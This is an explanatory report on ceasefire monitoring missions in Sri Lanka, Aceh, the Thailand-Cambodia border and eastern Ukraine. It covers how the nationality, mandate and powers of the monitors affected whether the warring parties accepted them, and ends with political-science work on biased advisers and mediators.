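The ceasefire barred offensive operations on land, at sea and in the air. According to Human Rights Watch, it also committed both sides to refrain from torture, abduction, extortion, intimidation and harassment of civilians. The mission's staff of about 60 investigated reported violations from Colombo, the capital, and six district offices in the north and east. Naval teams operated from Jaffna and Trincomalee, and a liaison office dealt with the Tigers in Kilinochchi, their stronghold.

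Norway appointed the head of mission, who had the final say on what the agreement meant. He could rule against one side without the other's consent, which no member of the Korean commission could do. But Norway also mediated the peace talks, and the two roles could conflict. A mediator needs both sides to keep talking, so it has a reason to play down a serious violation that a monitor has to report. A party that resented a ruling could also retaliate by obstructing the talks.

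The mission ruled against the Tigers much more often than against the government. Its count of violations is a poor guide to which side did more harm, because a minor breach such as harassing a shopkeeper counted the same as a grave one such as abduction.

The mission also reported against the government. In June 2006 it issued a report pointing to the Sri Lankan military's involvement in murders in the north and east, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *SLMM report exposes Sri Lankan military's complicity in violence and murder* (2006). The mission had prepared the report after talks in Geneva that February, where both sides reaffirmed the ceasefire. Talks planned for April never took place because violence was rising on both sides.

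### The European Union lists the Tigers as terrorists

In May 2006 the European Union put the Tigers on its list of terrorist organisations. The Tigers argued that a government could not be neutral once it had outlawed one of the parties, and demanded that monitors from the EU members Sweden, Denmark and Finland leave. The three countries withdrew their monitors at the end of the summer, including the head of mission, who was Swedish. Norway and Iceland could stay because they did not belong to the EU.

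The Tigers objected to the monitors' nationality. A Swedish officer who had judged complaints fairly for years had to leave, while a Norwegian with the same record could stay. Sweden now treated the Tigers as criminals but kept normal relations with the Sri Lankan government, so the Tigers had some reason to worry about what Sweden might do with the information its officers collected. They may also have been glad to have fewer witnesses as the fighting grew.

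Three of the five Nordic countries shared a sanctions policy, so a single EU decision made all three unacceptable, even though the five had looked like small, independent states. North Korea had similarly stopped accepting Poland and Czechoslovakia after their governments changed. A country can run this risk without belonging to a bloc, as Switzerland did when it adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia.

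The departures probably did not cause the ceasefire to fail. Human Rights Watch's *Sri Lanka* describes the agreement as effectively a dead letter from mid-2006, when both sides resumed major military operations. That was before the three countries had finished leaving. OISL, the UN human rights office's investigation of the conflict, found that the ceasefire had brought some respite but had not addressed the causes of the war, such as discrimination against minorities.

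The government announced on 2 January 2008 that it was leaving the ceasefire. Its withdrawal took effect on 16 January, according to the Office of the Coordinator for Counterterrorism's *Country Reports on Terrorism 2008* (2009), and the monitors stopped work the same day. The government's offensive killed more than 7,000 people that year and completely defeated the Tigers in 2009.

### A private centre tries to monitor Aceh

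Aceh is an Indonesian province at the northern end of Sumatra. The Free Aceh Movement, known by its Indonesian initials, GAM, began fighting for independence there in 1976, and the conflict killed about 15,000 people. The first outsider to monitor a truce was a private organisation, the Henry Dunant Centre in Geneva. Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding charity, describes the Centre as brand new when it arrived in 1999. The Centre arranged a "humanitarian pause" in 2000 and was soon managing joint security committees, a much larger job than it had planned. The pause collapsed in 2001.

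The centre tried again in December 2002, when it brokered a full ceasefire. Under the *Status of Mission Agreement* (Government of Indonesia and Henry Dunant Centre, 2002), the centre paid for all the monitoring. Each team had two members from the government's forces, two from GAM and two military observers from Thailand or the Philippines. APSN (2002) counted twelve teams at the start, with about 24 expected. A Joint Security Committee oversaw the teams and could impose sanctions on violators.

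At first the ceasefire worked. VOA's *Cease-Fire Monitors Help Peace in Indonesia's Troubled Aceh Province* (2003) reported more than three months of relative stability. People could travel more freely, and the two sides created a few demilitarised "peace zones". But GAM used the calm to recruit, raise money and campaign for independence, and the zones' opening ceremonies tended to turn into independence rallies. This infuriated the Indonesian army, parts of which had never supported the agreement.

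Accord (2008), a review of peace processes, describes how the committee stopped working. In January 2003 a rebel ambush killed a soldier, and both sides were soon committing more violations than the committee could investigate. In February the committee made two findings against the government. The army's representatives rejected both, and senior commanders questioned the committee's neutrality. GAM then vetoed action on a case against itself. The foreign officers couldn't break the deadlock. By March, mobs instigated by the security forces were attacking the committee's premises. In May the government imposed martial law and began its largest operation ever in the province, which eventually involved some 35,000 troops.

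The committee could punish violators, but it could not punish a party that objected. The centre's lack of political authority was also to blame, according to a paper from the East-West Center, a research institute in Hawaii. The centre had recognised that a state should ideally lead the monitoring, but Indonesia opposed any formal role for an international organisation, and the governments that financed the peace process avoided direct responsibility for it.

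Another East-West Center paper attributes the collapse to the underlying dispute over independence, which GAM wanted and Indonesia would not grant. This is the more convincing explanation of why the war resumed. Stronger monitors might have settled more complaints, but each side was using the ceasefire to prepare for a contest neither had given up. The Henry Dunant Centre, now called the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, made a similar point in its 2004 paper for mediators.

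### Why Indonesia accepted Europeans and its neighbours

In January 2005 the two sides began new talks in Helsinki under Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland. On 15 August they signed a peace agreement that created the Aceh Monitoring Mission (AMM). The EU ran the mission with five members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN): Thailand, Malaysia, Brunei, the Philippines and Singapore. Norway and Switzerland also took part. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Aceh Monitor Mission (AMM)* says both parties asked for this combination.

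Indonesia had ruled out the United Nations because of East Timor, a territory it had occupied, which voted to leave Indonesia in a UN-supervised referendum in August 1999. Ahtisaari told Accord that after this there was "no question of UN involvement" in Aceh. The Indonesian government regarded the conflict as an internal matter and did not want to give it international status. Ahtisaari also thought private organisations should not monitor peace agreements, which ruled out the Henry Dunant Centre's model.

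The EU was more acceptable because the agreement it would supervise kept Aceh inside Indonesia. But Indonesia did not want a purely European force either, according to *Mission Not So Impossible* (Schulze 2007), a study of the mission. The government had already been considering a role for ASEAN, whose members were neighbours with no interest in seeing Indonesia break up. It invited the five countries itself. European monitors probably gave GAM, whose leaders lived in exile in Sweden, some of the international attention it had sought for years.

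The two groups of monitors also had different skills. Pieter Feith, the Dutch diplomat who led the mission, writes that most of the Asian monitors could speak the language and many were Muslims, like most people in Aceh. The EU supplied the planning and the money. *The Aceh Peace Process* (Feith, 2007) describes a rule that a team with an Asian leader had a European deputy, and a team with a European leader had an Asian deputy. Feith's own principal deputy was a Thai general and later a Malaysian one.

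The EU was reluctant to monitor the ceasefire. Most member states thought it should concentrate on the Balkans and Africa, and its institutions argued over who would control the €15 million budget. The advance team reached Aceh without working mobile phones. Sweden provided more than €4 million of logistical support, and the British embassy in Jakarta did much of the organising. Even so, 82 people were in place when the ceasefire began. The full mission started a month later with 125 European and 93 ASEAN monitors.

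### Exchanging weapons for withdrawals

The *Memorandum of Understanding* between the Government of Indonesia and the Free Aceh Movement (GAM) required GAM to hand over 840 weapons in four stages between 15 September and 31 December 2005. Indonesia had to withdraw all the soldiers and police it had brought in from outside Aceh, also in four stages. Each withdrawal would follow as soon as the mission had verified that stage of the disarmament, so neither side had to finish its part before the other started.

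A weapon counted only if it had a steel barrel and a steel chamber and could fire lethal ammunition. This rule kept GAM from filling its quota with homemade or broken guns. Schulze gives the results of each round:

| Round in 2005 | Weapons handed in | Weapons accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| September | 279 | 243 |
| October | 291 | 233 |
| November | 286 | 222 |
| December | 162 | 142 |
| Total | 1,018 | 840 |

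The process nearly failed in November, when GAM replaced its representative on the disarmament team and the new man said there were no weapons left. EU monitors had already seen more weapons, and GAM eventually produced them. The mission cut up the weapons in public. On 21 December an Indonesian general, a former rebel commander and Feith destroyed the last of them with circular saws, according to Reuters' *Last rebel guns destroyed in Indonesia's Aceh* (2005).

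The mission had confirmed that GAM met its quota of 840 weapons, but this did not prove that GAM had no guns left. The quota was negotiated, and the agreement also required GAM to give up all its arms. Schulze reports a suspicion that GAM had understated its strength at 3,000 fighters to avoid handing in more weapons.

Indonesia withdrew 25,890 soldiers and 5,791 mobile police, a total of 31,681. It could keep 14,700 soldiers and 9,100 police in Aceh, and had to notify the mission before moving any unit larger than a platoon. In January and February 2006 the monitors counted the remaining forces in each district and concluded that the government had complied fully. After thirty years of war, GAM still distrusted the army's numbers, even though it had accepted the monitors who checked them.

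GAM also refused at first to give the mission the names of the 3,000 fighters who were to receive money for returning to civilian life. The government was asking for the same names, and GAM feared that it would use them to arrest the fighters if the peace failed, a danger that the monitors' good faith could not remove.

### The power to make a binding ruling

The Helsinki agreement let the monitors move freely throughout Aceh, and neither party could veto their operations. If the two sides disagreed about a shooting, for example, the monitors would hear both accounts and carry out their own forensic investigation. Feith would try to settle the matter with the parties and could then issue a binding ruling. If he could not resolve the dispute, Ahtisaari, as chairman of the organisation that had mediated the talks, would make the final decision.

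This arrangement removed the veto that had paralysed the 2003 committee. It also put one person in charge of each decision, so the monitors did not have to vote as they had in Korea and Indochina. In practice, Feith and the parties settled most problems by consensus at weekly meetings in Banda Aceh, the provincial capital, and at similar meetings in the districts. The parties probably found it easier to compromise because they knew Feith could decide for them if they didn't. More than once, the government publicly joined statements condemning its own army for excesses.

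Schulze reports that neither GAM nor the army challenged any of the mission's rulings on violent incidents, which she credits to the mission's impartiality. The lack of challenges is good evidence that both sides accepted Feith's authority, though there were only a few such incidents. The mission could not enforce its rulings, so they were "binding" only in the sense that the parties had promised to obey them.

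The monitors may also have avoided conflict by leaving the most sensitive subjects alone. Their mandate included human rights, but they did little about them. One senior member told Schulze that the mission would have been finished if it had announced a focus on human rights in 2005. Some of his colleagues complained that their superiors ignored or silenced them when they raised abuses. GAM thought the mission had been less forceful about human rights and prisoners whose right to an amnesty the government disputed than about weapons and troops.

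Schulze counts this restraint as one reason the mission succeeded, which is plausible but uncomfortable. The host could have ended the mission, and the monitors chose to protect the parts of the agreement that both sides most wanted them to check.

### The tsunami, the war and the monitors' nationality

Aceh's peace process began before the tsunami that devastated its coast on 26 December 2004. Secret contacts had begun in 2003, and Ahtisaari recalls learning a few days before Christmas 2004 that both sides were ready to talk. Feith believes that the disaster strengthened the parties' will to end the war and that survivors put enormous pressure on them to do so. The tsunami also killed tens of thousands of people in Sri Lanka, where full-scale war returned within two years.

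Schulze gives more weight to changes in the war and in Indonesian politics. Martial law had badly weakened GAM's forces and almost destroyed its shadow government. GAM had also found that it had less foreign support than it had thought. In 2004 Indonesians elected a president, Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono, who wanted a settlement and could get the army and parliament to accept one. In February 2005 GAM agreed to consider self-government instead of independence, which removed the dispute that had wrecked the earlier ceasefire. Small Arms Survey (2009) likewise lists high-level commitment among the main reasons the peace process succeeded.

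The monitors' nationality cannot explain much of the difference between 2003 and 2005. Thai and Filipino officers served in both missions, including a few of the same people. They failed in 2003, when they worked for a private employer, could not overrule the parties, and faced two sides that still expected to win. In 2005 they had the EU's backing, their head of mission could make rulings, and the parties had already agreed on Aceh's future. These changes happened at the same time, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. A European Commission official quoted by Schulze thought domestic factors mattered most because outsiders "cannot impose peace".

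Nationality mattered more at the start, because it determined which monitors Indonesia would admit. Indonesia would not have admitted a UN mission with the same powers and equally capable staff. The AMM also faced the danger that had divided the SLMM, since most of its monitors worked for the EU. If the EU had listed GAM as a terrorist group during the mission, GAM could have demanded that they leave. The AMM finished its work and closed in December 2006 after fifteen months, with only 36 monitors left, so it had less time than the SLMM to lose the acceptance of either side.

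### Southeast Asian observers between Thailand and Cambodia

ASEAN is now monitoring a border dispute between two of its own members. In July 2025 Thailand and Cambodia fought for five days over stretches of border they had never marked out. The fighting killed at least 48 people, according to TRT World's *Thailand and Cambodia sign expanded ceasefire with Trump present at ASEAN summit*. President Donald Trump warned them to stop or risk their trade talks with the United States, and he and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, arranged a ceasefire. In October they signed a fuller agreement that provided for observers from ASEAN states. Thailand and Cambodia fought again in December and agreed on another ceasefire on the 27th.

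There are two observer teams, one in each country. On 25 June 2026, the Thai army took a 13-member delegation to a site where it alleged landmines had been used, damaged tourist sites near the Preah Vihear temple, and a village hit by rockets. The delegation included Philippine, Indonesian and Malaysian observers as well as Thai representatives, according to The Nation's *Thailand opens border area to ASEAN observers near Preah Vihear* (2026). The Thai newspaper presented the visit as proof of Thailand's transparency.

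On the same day, Cambodian officials took the other team, led by a Philippine head of mission, to a pagoda in a border village. Cambodia's defence ministry said Thai forces had indiscriminately attacked a school, a hospital and homes in the area, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *ASEAN Observer Team Visits Tamone Sen Chey Border Area* (2026). Each government showed the observers damage it blamed on the other, then publicised their visit.

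Beltran (2026), in *Asean monitors*, reports analysts' concern that observers who cannot enforce their findings may simply validate the two sides' rival propaganda. Lack of enforcement cannot be the whole problem, because the American civilians in the Sinai and the monitors in Aceh could not enforce theirs either. But they had a right to go and look for themselves, and could tell both sides what they found. Observers who depend on an army to choose the site and explain the damage are much less likely to discover anything that army wants to hide.

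The observers' nationality does not appear to be the obstacle. Thailand and Cambodia have both admitted officers from neighbouring countries. In August 2026 Cambodia's defence ministry called for the observers to have a stronger role and mandate to verify the ceasefire, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Reaffirms Support for ASEAN Observer Team During Visit* (2026). Thailand, the stronger military power, would have to accept the same scrutiny on its side of the border. The agency's *Cambodia Reaffirms Support for ASEAN Observer Team in Monitoring Border Ceasefire* (2026) reported that the Philippine-led team was still meeting Cambodian commanders in October.

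## Ukraine from 2014: a large mission that included nationals of the parties

From 2014 to 2022, unarmed civilians from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) monitored the war in eastern Ukraine. The OSCE has 57 member states in Europe, Central Asia and North America, including Russia and Ukraine. Its Special Monitoring Mission (SMM) grew to more than 1,200 staff. Its monitors included Russians, and its locally hired staff included Ukrainians. The SMM published its findings every day and had a mandate to work throughout Ukraine, whereas the ASEAN observers in Thailand and Cambodia go where their hosts take them.

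### A mandate that needed 57 votes

Protesters drove Ukraine's president from office in February 2014, and Russian forces then seized Crimea. Ukraine asked the OSCE for monitors. The OSCE decides by consensus, so any member can block a mission. Several attempts to reach agreement failed, according to The Irish Times' *OSCE to send monitors to Ukraine for six months*, and Western diplomats blamed Russia for the delay. All 57 members agreed to the mission on 21 March.

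*OSCE to send Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine* (Liechtenstein, 2014) reports that the states argued most about where the mission could go, so the monitors' nationality was not the main obstacle. The states settled on "throughout Ukraine" and named nine places, including Donetsk, but did not mention Crimea. OSCE's *Permanent Council Decision No. 1117* records that Ukraine, the United States, Canada and Russia each attached a statement interpreting the text. Russia held that Crimea now belonged to it. The vague wording made the vote possible, but it kept the monitors from ever entering Crimea, where the crisis had begun.

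The mission's aim under the decision (OSCE, 2014) was to help reduce tensions. Neukirch (2015), in a chapter for the OSCE's yearbook, lists the monitors' tasks, which included reporting any restriction on their own movement. A party that turned back a patrol could therefore expect the incident to appear in the mission's reports.

The mission began with 100 monitors and could add up to 400 more. Its mandate lasted six months, and the OSCE's Permanent Council could renew it if Ukraine asked, according to *Adam Kobieracki*, a Ukraine Crisis Media Center report on a briefing by a senior OSCE official. In 2015 the council raised the limit to 1,000 monitors and began to renew the mission for a year at a time. The March 2017 renewal came with a budget of €105.5 million, according to UNIAN (2017), a Ukrainian news agency. The mission had about 700 monitors in 2020. In December 2021 it had 678 monitors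 and 612 other staff, according to an OSCE status report (2021).

### What the Minsk agreements added

In April 2014, armed groups backed by Russia began seizing towns in Ukraine's Donetsk and Luhansk regions, together known as the Donbas. Talks in Minsk, Belarus, produced ceasefire agreements in September 2014 and February 2015. The SMM now had to check whether the two sides had stopped shooting and pulled back their heavy weapons, which was much harder than its original mandate.

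Under the February agreement, each side had to pull its larger artillery back far enough to leave at least 50 kilometres between the two sides' guns. The gap for rocket launchers was 70 or 140 kilometres, depending on the type. A patrol that found a howitzer in a village ten kilometres from the front could therefore report a violation even if the gun had never fired.

Ukraine regarded Russia as the attacker. Russia signed the agreements but insisted that it was a mediator in a conflict between Ukrainians. It could therefore vote on the mission's future while denying that the limits applied to any forces of its own.

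### Patrols, cameras and counting by ear

Monitors patrolled by day in armoured vehicles. They looked for heavy weapons near the front, counted withdrawn weapons at storage sites and talked to residents. They generally did not patrol after dark because it was too dangerous, although much of the shooting took place at night. Fixed cameras along the front and some of the mission's drones provided some monitoring at night.

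When monitors in a front-line town heard explosions, they recorded the time, the number, and the rough distance and direction. The mission also counted projectiles filmed by cameras at the edge of town. Its staff added these observations to public reports. One OSCE daily summary lists 842 ceasefire violations in the Donetsk region, including 78 explosions, down from 1,463 violations in the previous reporting period. It lists eight in the Luhansk region, down from 161.

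OstroV's *OSCE SMM records almost 49 thousand facts of violations in Donbas* (2021) reports that the mission recorded at least 48,749 violations in the year after a new ceasefire began on 27 July 2020. Just over half, 25,005, were bursts of gunfire. The rest were 13,975 explosions, 9,316 projectiles in flight, 265 muzzle flashes and 188 illumination flares.

As in Sri Lanka, the total did not measure harm, because a burst from a machine gun counted the same as an exploding artillery shell.

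### What the totals show

The mission's annual figures, as reported by Kyiv Post, UATV (2022) and Ukrinform's *SMM faced freedom of movement restrictions almost 850 times last year* (2021), show a steep fall in violations:

| Year | Ceasefire violations | Restrictions on monitors' movement |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 299,633 | not given |
| 2020 | 134,767 | almost 850 |
| 2021 | almost 94,000 | 851 |

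Most of the improvement came suddenly, with the ceasefire of July 2020. The mission recorded an average of 623 violations a day along the 420-kilometre front before the ceasefire, and 33 a day for the rest of that year. The drop is too large to be explained by monitors looking in the wrong places, so the ceasefire must have reduced the fighting.

The effect did not last, although the annual totals hide this. In the two weeks to 7 February 2021, the mission recorded 1,697 violations, or about 121 a day. In the two weeks to 12 December it recorded 7,322, or 523 a day, close to the level before the ceasefire. The mission had no means of stopping the truce from collapsing.

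### Where patrols had to turn back

About 96% of the restrictions in 2020 took place in areas outside the Ukrainian government's control. Most of the restrictions were in the south of the Donetsk region, in territory held by the armed groups, according to Ukrinform. Only about 34 took place elsewhere. The total excludes cases in which mines or unexploded shells blocked the way.

These figures are good evidence that the Russian-backed side obstructed patrols far more than Ukraine did. They also mean that the mission knew less about that side.

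The border was an even larger gap, because Ukraine had lost control of about 400 kilometres of its frontier with Russia, and soldiers or weapons could cross there without passing the front. SMM patrols visited crossing points in this area but could not watch them continuously. A separate OSCE mission observed two crossings from the Russian side until Russia refused to renew it in 2021. In August 2018, an SMM drone filmed trucks crossing at night on a dirt track with no checkpoint. The mission could report the trucks but not what they carried or who had sent them.

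### Drones under interference

Drones could observe places where armed men had stopped a patrol, but both sides could interfere with them. A drone relies on satellite signals to find its position and on a radio link to its operator. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise, and the drone may have to turn back or crash.

The mission's drones came under fire from the ground four times in the two weeks to 7 February 2021, including three times in areas outside government control. They also encountered probable jamming 33 times, on both sides of the front, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM's freedom of movement restricted 22 times over past two weeks* (2021). In all of 2021, the mission recorded 2,386 cases of signal interference, about 6.5 a day.

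One side imposed almost all the ground restrictions, but interference with drones was less one-sided. Ukraine may sometimes have jammed the mission's drones by accident while targeting Russian ones. Monitors could rarely prove intent, because a jammer can work from a distance and leaves no damage to examine. The sensors in the Sinai had been simpler and easier to tamper with, but they worked because Egypt and Israel both left them alone.

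### Reporting facts without naming the culprit

The SMM did not formally attribute violations to either side. It wrote in its status report for December 2021, "We do not conduct investigations, but report on facts". UATV's figures for 2021 include 1,133 explosions that the mission attributed to tanks, mortars, artillery or rocket launchers. Both sides had all four kinds of weapon, so the weapon type alone did not show which side had fired.

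Readers could sometimes work out from the monitors' findings who was responsible for an attack. In January 2015, rockets killed about 30 people in Mariupol, a city under Ukrainian control. Monitors examined the craters and reported that the rockets had come from the east and north-east, from areas held by the armed groups. But this method requires a fresh crater that monitors can reach, so it is of little use for the many violations that the mission only heard from a distance.

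The restraint probably helped the SMM survive, since Russia could end it by withholding its vote. It also let governments that did not want to take sides cite the total number of violations and call on everyone to stop. However, formal attribution might not have changed much. India and Canada named North Vietnam as a violator in 1962, and the war still grew.

### Russians on patrol and suspicions of spying

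The monitors came from more than 40 OSCE countries. Russians served alongside Americans and other citizens of NATO states, while Ukrainians worked as interpreters and in other local posts. The mix of nationalities made it harder for Moscow to dismiss the mission as Western, and harder for members of a mixed patrol to agree on a false report.

Mixing nationalities on a patrol did nothing to prevent leaks, however. A Russian monitor checking a Ukrainian position for howitzers might tell his government about the trenches and radios there. In 2018 the German broadcaster ARD reported that Russia's security service had obtained confidential profiles of the mission's staff. The mission's published reports carried some of the same risk, since they gave the locations of weapons the monitors had seen.

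In February 2026, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, also complained that Russians were under-represented among OSCE staff, according to Vindobona's *Swiss Mission for Peace* (2026). Including Russian monitors had not persuaded Russia that the OSCE was impartial.

### The end of the mission

Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the OSCE evacuated its international monitors. Dispatch News Desk's *Mandate of OSCE Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine extended by 1 year* had reported that the council's last renewal ran until 31 March 2022. Russia would not agree to another extension, so the mission closed. By then it had no ceasefire to monitor, but the rules would have let Russia close it at any earlier renewal, even if the other 56 members had wanted to keep it.

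Many Ukrainian staff lived in the places they had helped monitor and could not leave as the foreign staff did. Later in 2022, Russian-controlled authorities detained three of them, Vadym Golda, Maksym Petrov and Dmytro Shabanov, and accused them of espionage. Vindobona's *OSCE Diplomatic Visit to Ukraine* reports that ambassadors from 23 OSCE states demanded their release in July 2026. Ukraine's foreign minister repeated the demand in December.

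The detentions matter for any future mission because monitors need interpreters and drivers who know the area, and routine work such as noting where guns are can look like spying. A promise of immunity gives local employees little protection if the government that made it may later withdraw its consent.

### What eight years of reports achieved

Critics of the SMM can point out that it was still recording hundreds of violations a day five years after the first Minsk agreement, and that its reports did not deter the invasion. The Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, acknowledged that the mission had satisfied neither Kyiv nor Moscow, according to UNN's *OSCE declares readiness to monitor future ceasefire between Ukraine and Russia* (2025).

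Defenders can answer that the monitors did more than count. According to an OSCE daily report (2021), the mission was helping with the operation and repair of essential civilian infrastructure. For instance, if shelling cut a power line between the two armies, both armies had to hold their fire for a few hours while a crew repaired it. The mission could carry messages between commanders, get their assurances and send a patrol to watch during the repair. It also helped to arrange local ceasefires and made it easier for aid organisations to deliver supplies.

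The repairs succeeded because both armies gained by letting the crews work, since people on both sides of the front needed water and electricity. The mission failed in other ways because the armies had no such common interest in ending the war on terms the other could accept. Similarly, violence fell in the ceasefire of July 2020 once Ukraine, Russia and the OSCE had agreed on extra measures to strengthen it.

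The daily reports also left a day-by-day public record of violations, damage and obstruction. Historians and prosecutors can still use it, although it has the least information about nights, the border and the areas where patrols most often had to turn back. The mission acknowledged the limits of its influence in its status report: "It is up to the sides to stop the fighting".

### An American-led plan

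In January 2026, the Coalition of the Willing, a group of mostly European countries that support Ukraine, proposed a different kind of monitor. Its *Paris Declaration* (2026) describes continuous monitoring led by the United States, with contributions from coalition members. A Special Commission would deal with breaches and decide who was responsible, which would fill one of the largest gaps in the SMM's work.

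Officials expected the system to rely on drones, sensors and satellites instead of American troops, according to Al Jazeera's *US backs security guarantees for Ukraine, as France and UK pledge troops* (2026). Satellites can photograph a gun even where monitors would be stopped at a checkpoint, but they will miss most small-arms fire and may pass over only after a gun has moved. Drones could watch for longer if the armies allowed it. Both armies are far more practised at jamming and shooting down drones than they were in 2021, so they would need to agree not to interfere with the monitors' drones and find a way to recognise them.

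The choice of members is a bigger difficulty. OSW's *Paris Declaration a tool to influence US policy* (2026), an analysis from a research centre in Warsaw, describes the Special Commission as made up of coalition representatives. The declaration itself promises only that the coalition will have seats on it. Either way, countries that arm Ukraine would be judging whether Russia had broken the ceasefire. Russia would have little reason to accept their findings, and OSW expected it to reject the Paris arrangements as they stood.

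At the same summit, France and Britain said they were ready to send troops after a ceasefire, as part of a European-led force that would help rebuild Ukraine's army, according to Geo News' *US backs security guarantees for Ukraine at summit of Kyiv's allies* (2026). The force would have a different job from the monitors, but Russia may not distinguish between the two when many of the same governments supply both.

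Russia has rejected the troops. In November 2026, President Vladimir Putin told two American envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, that European forces in Ukraine would be unacceptable, according to Russian media reports cited in Știrile ProTV's *Putin i-a lăsat două ore să aștepte pe emisarii lui Trump*. His aide Yuri Ushakov warned that sending coalition forces after the war would lead to endless fighting, according to Soha's *Rò rỉ danh sách "6 điều kiện mới của Nga"* (2026). These objections do not necessarily rule out American drones or satellites.

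Moscow also refused to create the demilitarised buffer zones that Ukraine wanted. Their absence would make monitoring harder for anyone. In the Sinai buffer zone, any army truck without permission was a violation. Where two armies stay close together, monitors must work out which of many ordinary movements break the agreement.

### Switzerland's year as OSCE chair

Switzerland held the OSCE's rotating chair in 2026 and tried to secure the organisation a role in any ceasefire. A new OSCE mission would again need the approval of all 57 members. Finland, the previous chair, had said in December 2025 that the OSCE was ready to send one. Ignazio Cassis, the Swiss foreign minister, said then that Ukraine's attitude had softened and that the country would be grateful for OSCE monitors.

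Cassis said in an interview, reported in Ratopati's *Swiss see key role for OSCE in Ukraine war ceasefire*, that the OSCE could deploy several dozen people quickly but was too small to monitor a 1,300-kilometre front alone. The SMM had 678 monitors for a 420-kilometre front. At the same ratio, the longer front would need about 2,100.

Cassis became chair in January and, in a speech published by the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), asked the OSCE's secretary-general to step up preparations for a ceasefire. The two men visited Kyiv on 2 February and stressed that the organisation was ready to support monitoring (OSCE, 2026). Four days later they were in Moscow, on the first visit there by an OSCE official since the invasion (blue News, *Cassis visited Lavrov in Moscow*, 2026).

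Cassis gave Ukraine and Russia the same three sets of ideas, on European security, the OSCE's role in a peace process and OSCE reform. He admitted that the SMM had left mistrust, according to European Pravda's *OSCE says it presented three sets of proposals to Ukraine and Russia* (2026). In Moscow he offered the OSCE's help with monitoring and verification. Lavrov had said in his opening remarks that the organisation was in deep crisis and close to destroying itself.

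Tanner (2026), in *The OSCE in a post-war scenario in Ukraine*, examined what the OSCE could realistically do after a ceasefire and under what political and operational conditions. He wrote in June, when a ceasefire still seemed far away to him.

Switzerland had more success inside the organisation, where members approved budgets for 2026 and 2027 after several years of deadlock. But at the ministers' meeting in Lugano on 3 December, Cassis acknowledged that the conditions for peace in Ukraine did not yet exist, according to Deutschlandfunk's *OSZE-Konferenz in Lugano begonnen* (2026). Members had also not agreed on who would chair the OSCE in 2027. Cassis warned that the organisation would be paralysed without a chair, according to Report's *OSCE chairmanship deadlock threatens organization's future, Cassis says* (2026). The consensus rule that let Russia end the SMM could therefore also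 stop the OSCE from preparing a successor.

### A short truce and talks about monitoring

Russia and Ukraine managed one local ceasefire in 2026. It began in the Kherson region on 27 October to let aid in and residents out (Holland and Dysa, 2026, *Russia, Ukraine agree on ceasefire in embattled town, to hold peace talks*). It lasted until 1 November, when Russia refused to extend it. Axadle's *Longest Truce in Ukraine War Ends in Kherson* reports that neither side complained of a breach. But a Ukrainian officer claimed that Russia had used the pause to bring in troops, move ammunition and scout Ukrainian positions. Impartial monitors with drones could have checked at least the claims about troops and ammunition, though a truce for delivering aid might not forbid either side from reinforcing.

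Talks between Russia, Ukraine and the United States resumed in Abu Dhabi on 10 November after a nine-month break. The organisers planned to begin with ceasefire monitoring and post-war security, according to UA.News' *Abu Dhabi to resume talks on ceasefire monitoring*. Ukraine wanted an immediate ceasefire as the first step towards a settlement. Putin refused any general ceasefire before a full peace deal because he thought Ukraine would use it to rest and rearm, according to WKNO's *U.S.-mediated talks on ending Russia-Ukraine war begin in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

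Monitors might ease that fear by showing that neither army was using the pause to build up, but only if the ceasefire limited reinforcements and allowed inspections well behind the front. After the talks, Kushner wrote on X that nothing except humanitarian measures would be final before a comprehensive agreement.

Kushner said both sides had also agreed to include European governments in the next round. An unnamed source close to the negotiations expected the meeting in early December and gave it a 10% chance of reducing the fighting, according to UNN's *Russia has agreed to a new format for peace talks on Ukraine* (2026). On 25 November, a Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that no date had been set and that Moscow was ready to continue in the Abu Dhabi format, according to Report's *Ukraine, Russia, US and Europe could hold talks before Christmas* (2026). European, Ukrainian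 and American officials met in early December to align their positions before talks with Russia, according to Fenbert's *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (2026).

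## What theory and statistics say about neutral and partial monitors

Russia would probably reject findings from countries that arm Ukraine, yet Egypt accepted monitors from the United States, which armed Israel. Political scientists have studied when it makes sense to believe a source that favours one side. Most of their work is about advisers and mediators, so it needs some adjustment to apply to monitors.

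### Why a biased adviser can be useful

In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert modelled how a rational decision maker should use imperfect advice. Suppose a prime minister deciding whether to sign an arms agreement consults a general who dislikes almost all such agreements. If he advises her not to sign, she learns very little, because he would probably have said that anyway. If he advises her to sign, his advice is strong evidence that the agreement is good, stronger than a neutral adviser's approval would be.

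Calvert found that it can be rational to listen mainly to people who share one's leaning, even when their advice is no easier to get. If the prime minister is already inclined to reject the agreement, only strong evidence should change her mind, and the general's approval would provide it. Myers (1998) applied the argument to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*. She pointed out that an unexpected warning from a biased adviser can alert leaders to a danger before they act, which matters to leaders who will have to answer for their mistakes.

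The adviser in Calvert's model recommends each option with a fixed probability, which may favour one of them, and doesn't decide whether to lie. Governments that send mediators or monitors have aims of their own, so the parties also have to ask whether those governments have a reason to tell the truth.

### Why a peacemaker may exaggerate

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) compares two attempts to persuade a government to back down. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. This was true, but Galtieri did not believe it. In 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin warned the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms.

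Kydd argues that Haig sympathised with Britain and would have given the same warning if Britain had been bluffing. Russia sympathised with Serbia, so it had no reason to frighten Milosevic into an unnecessary concession. Kydd acknowledges a rival account, in which Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims and the invasion threat was unimportant.

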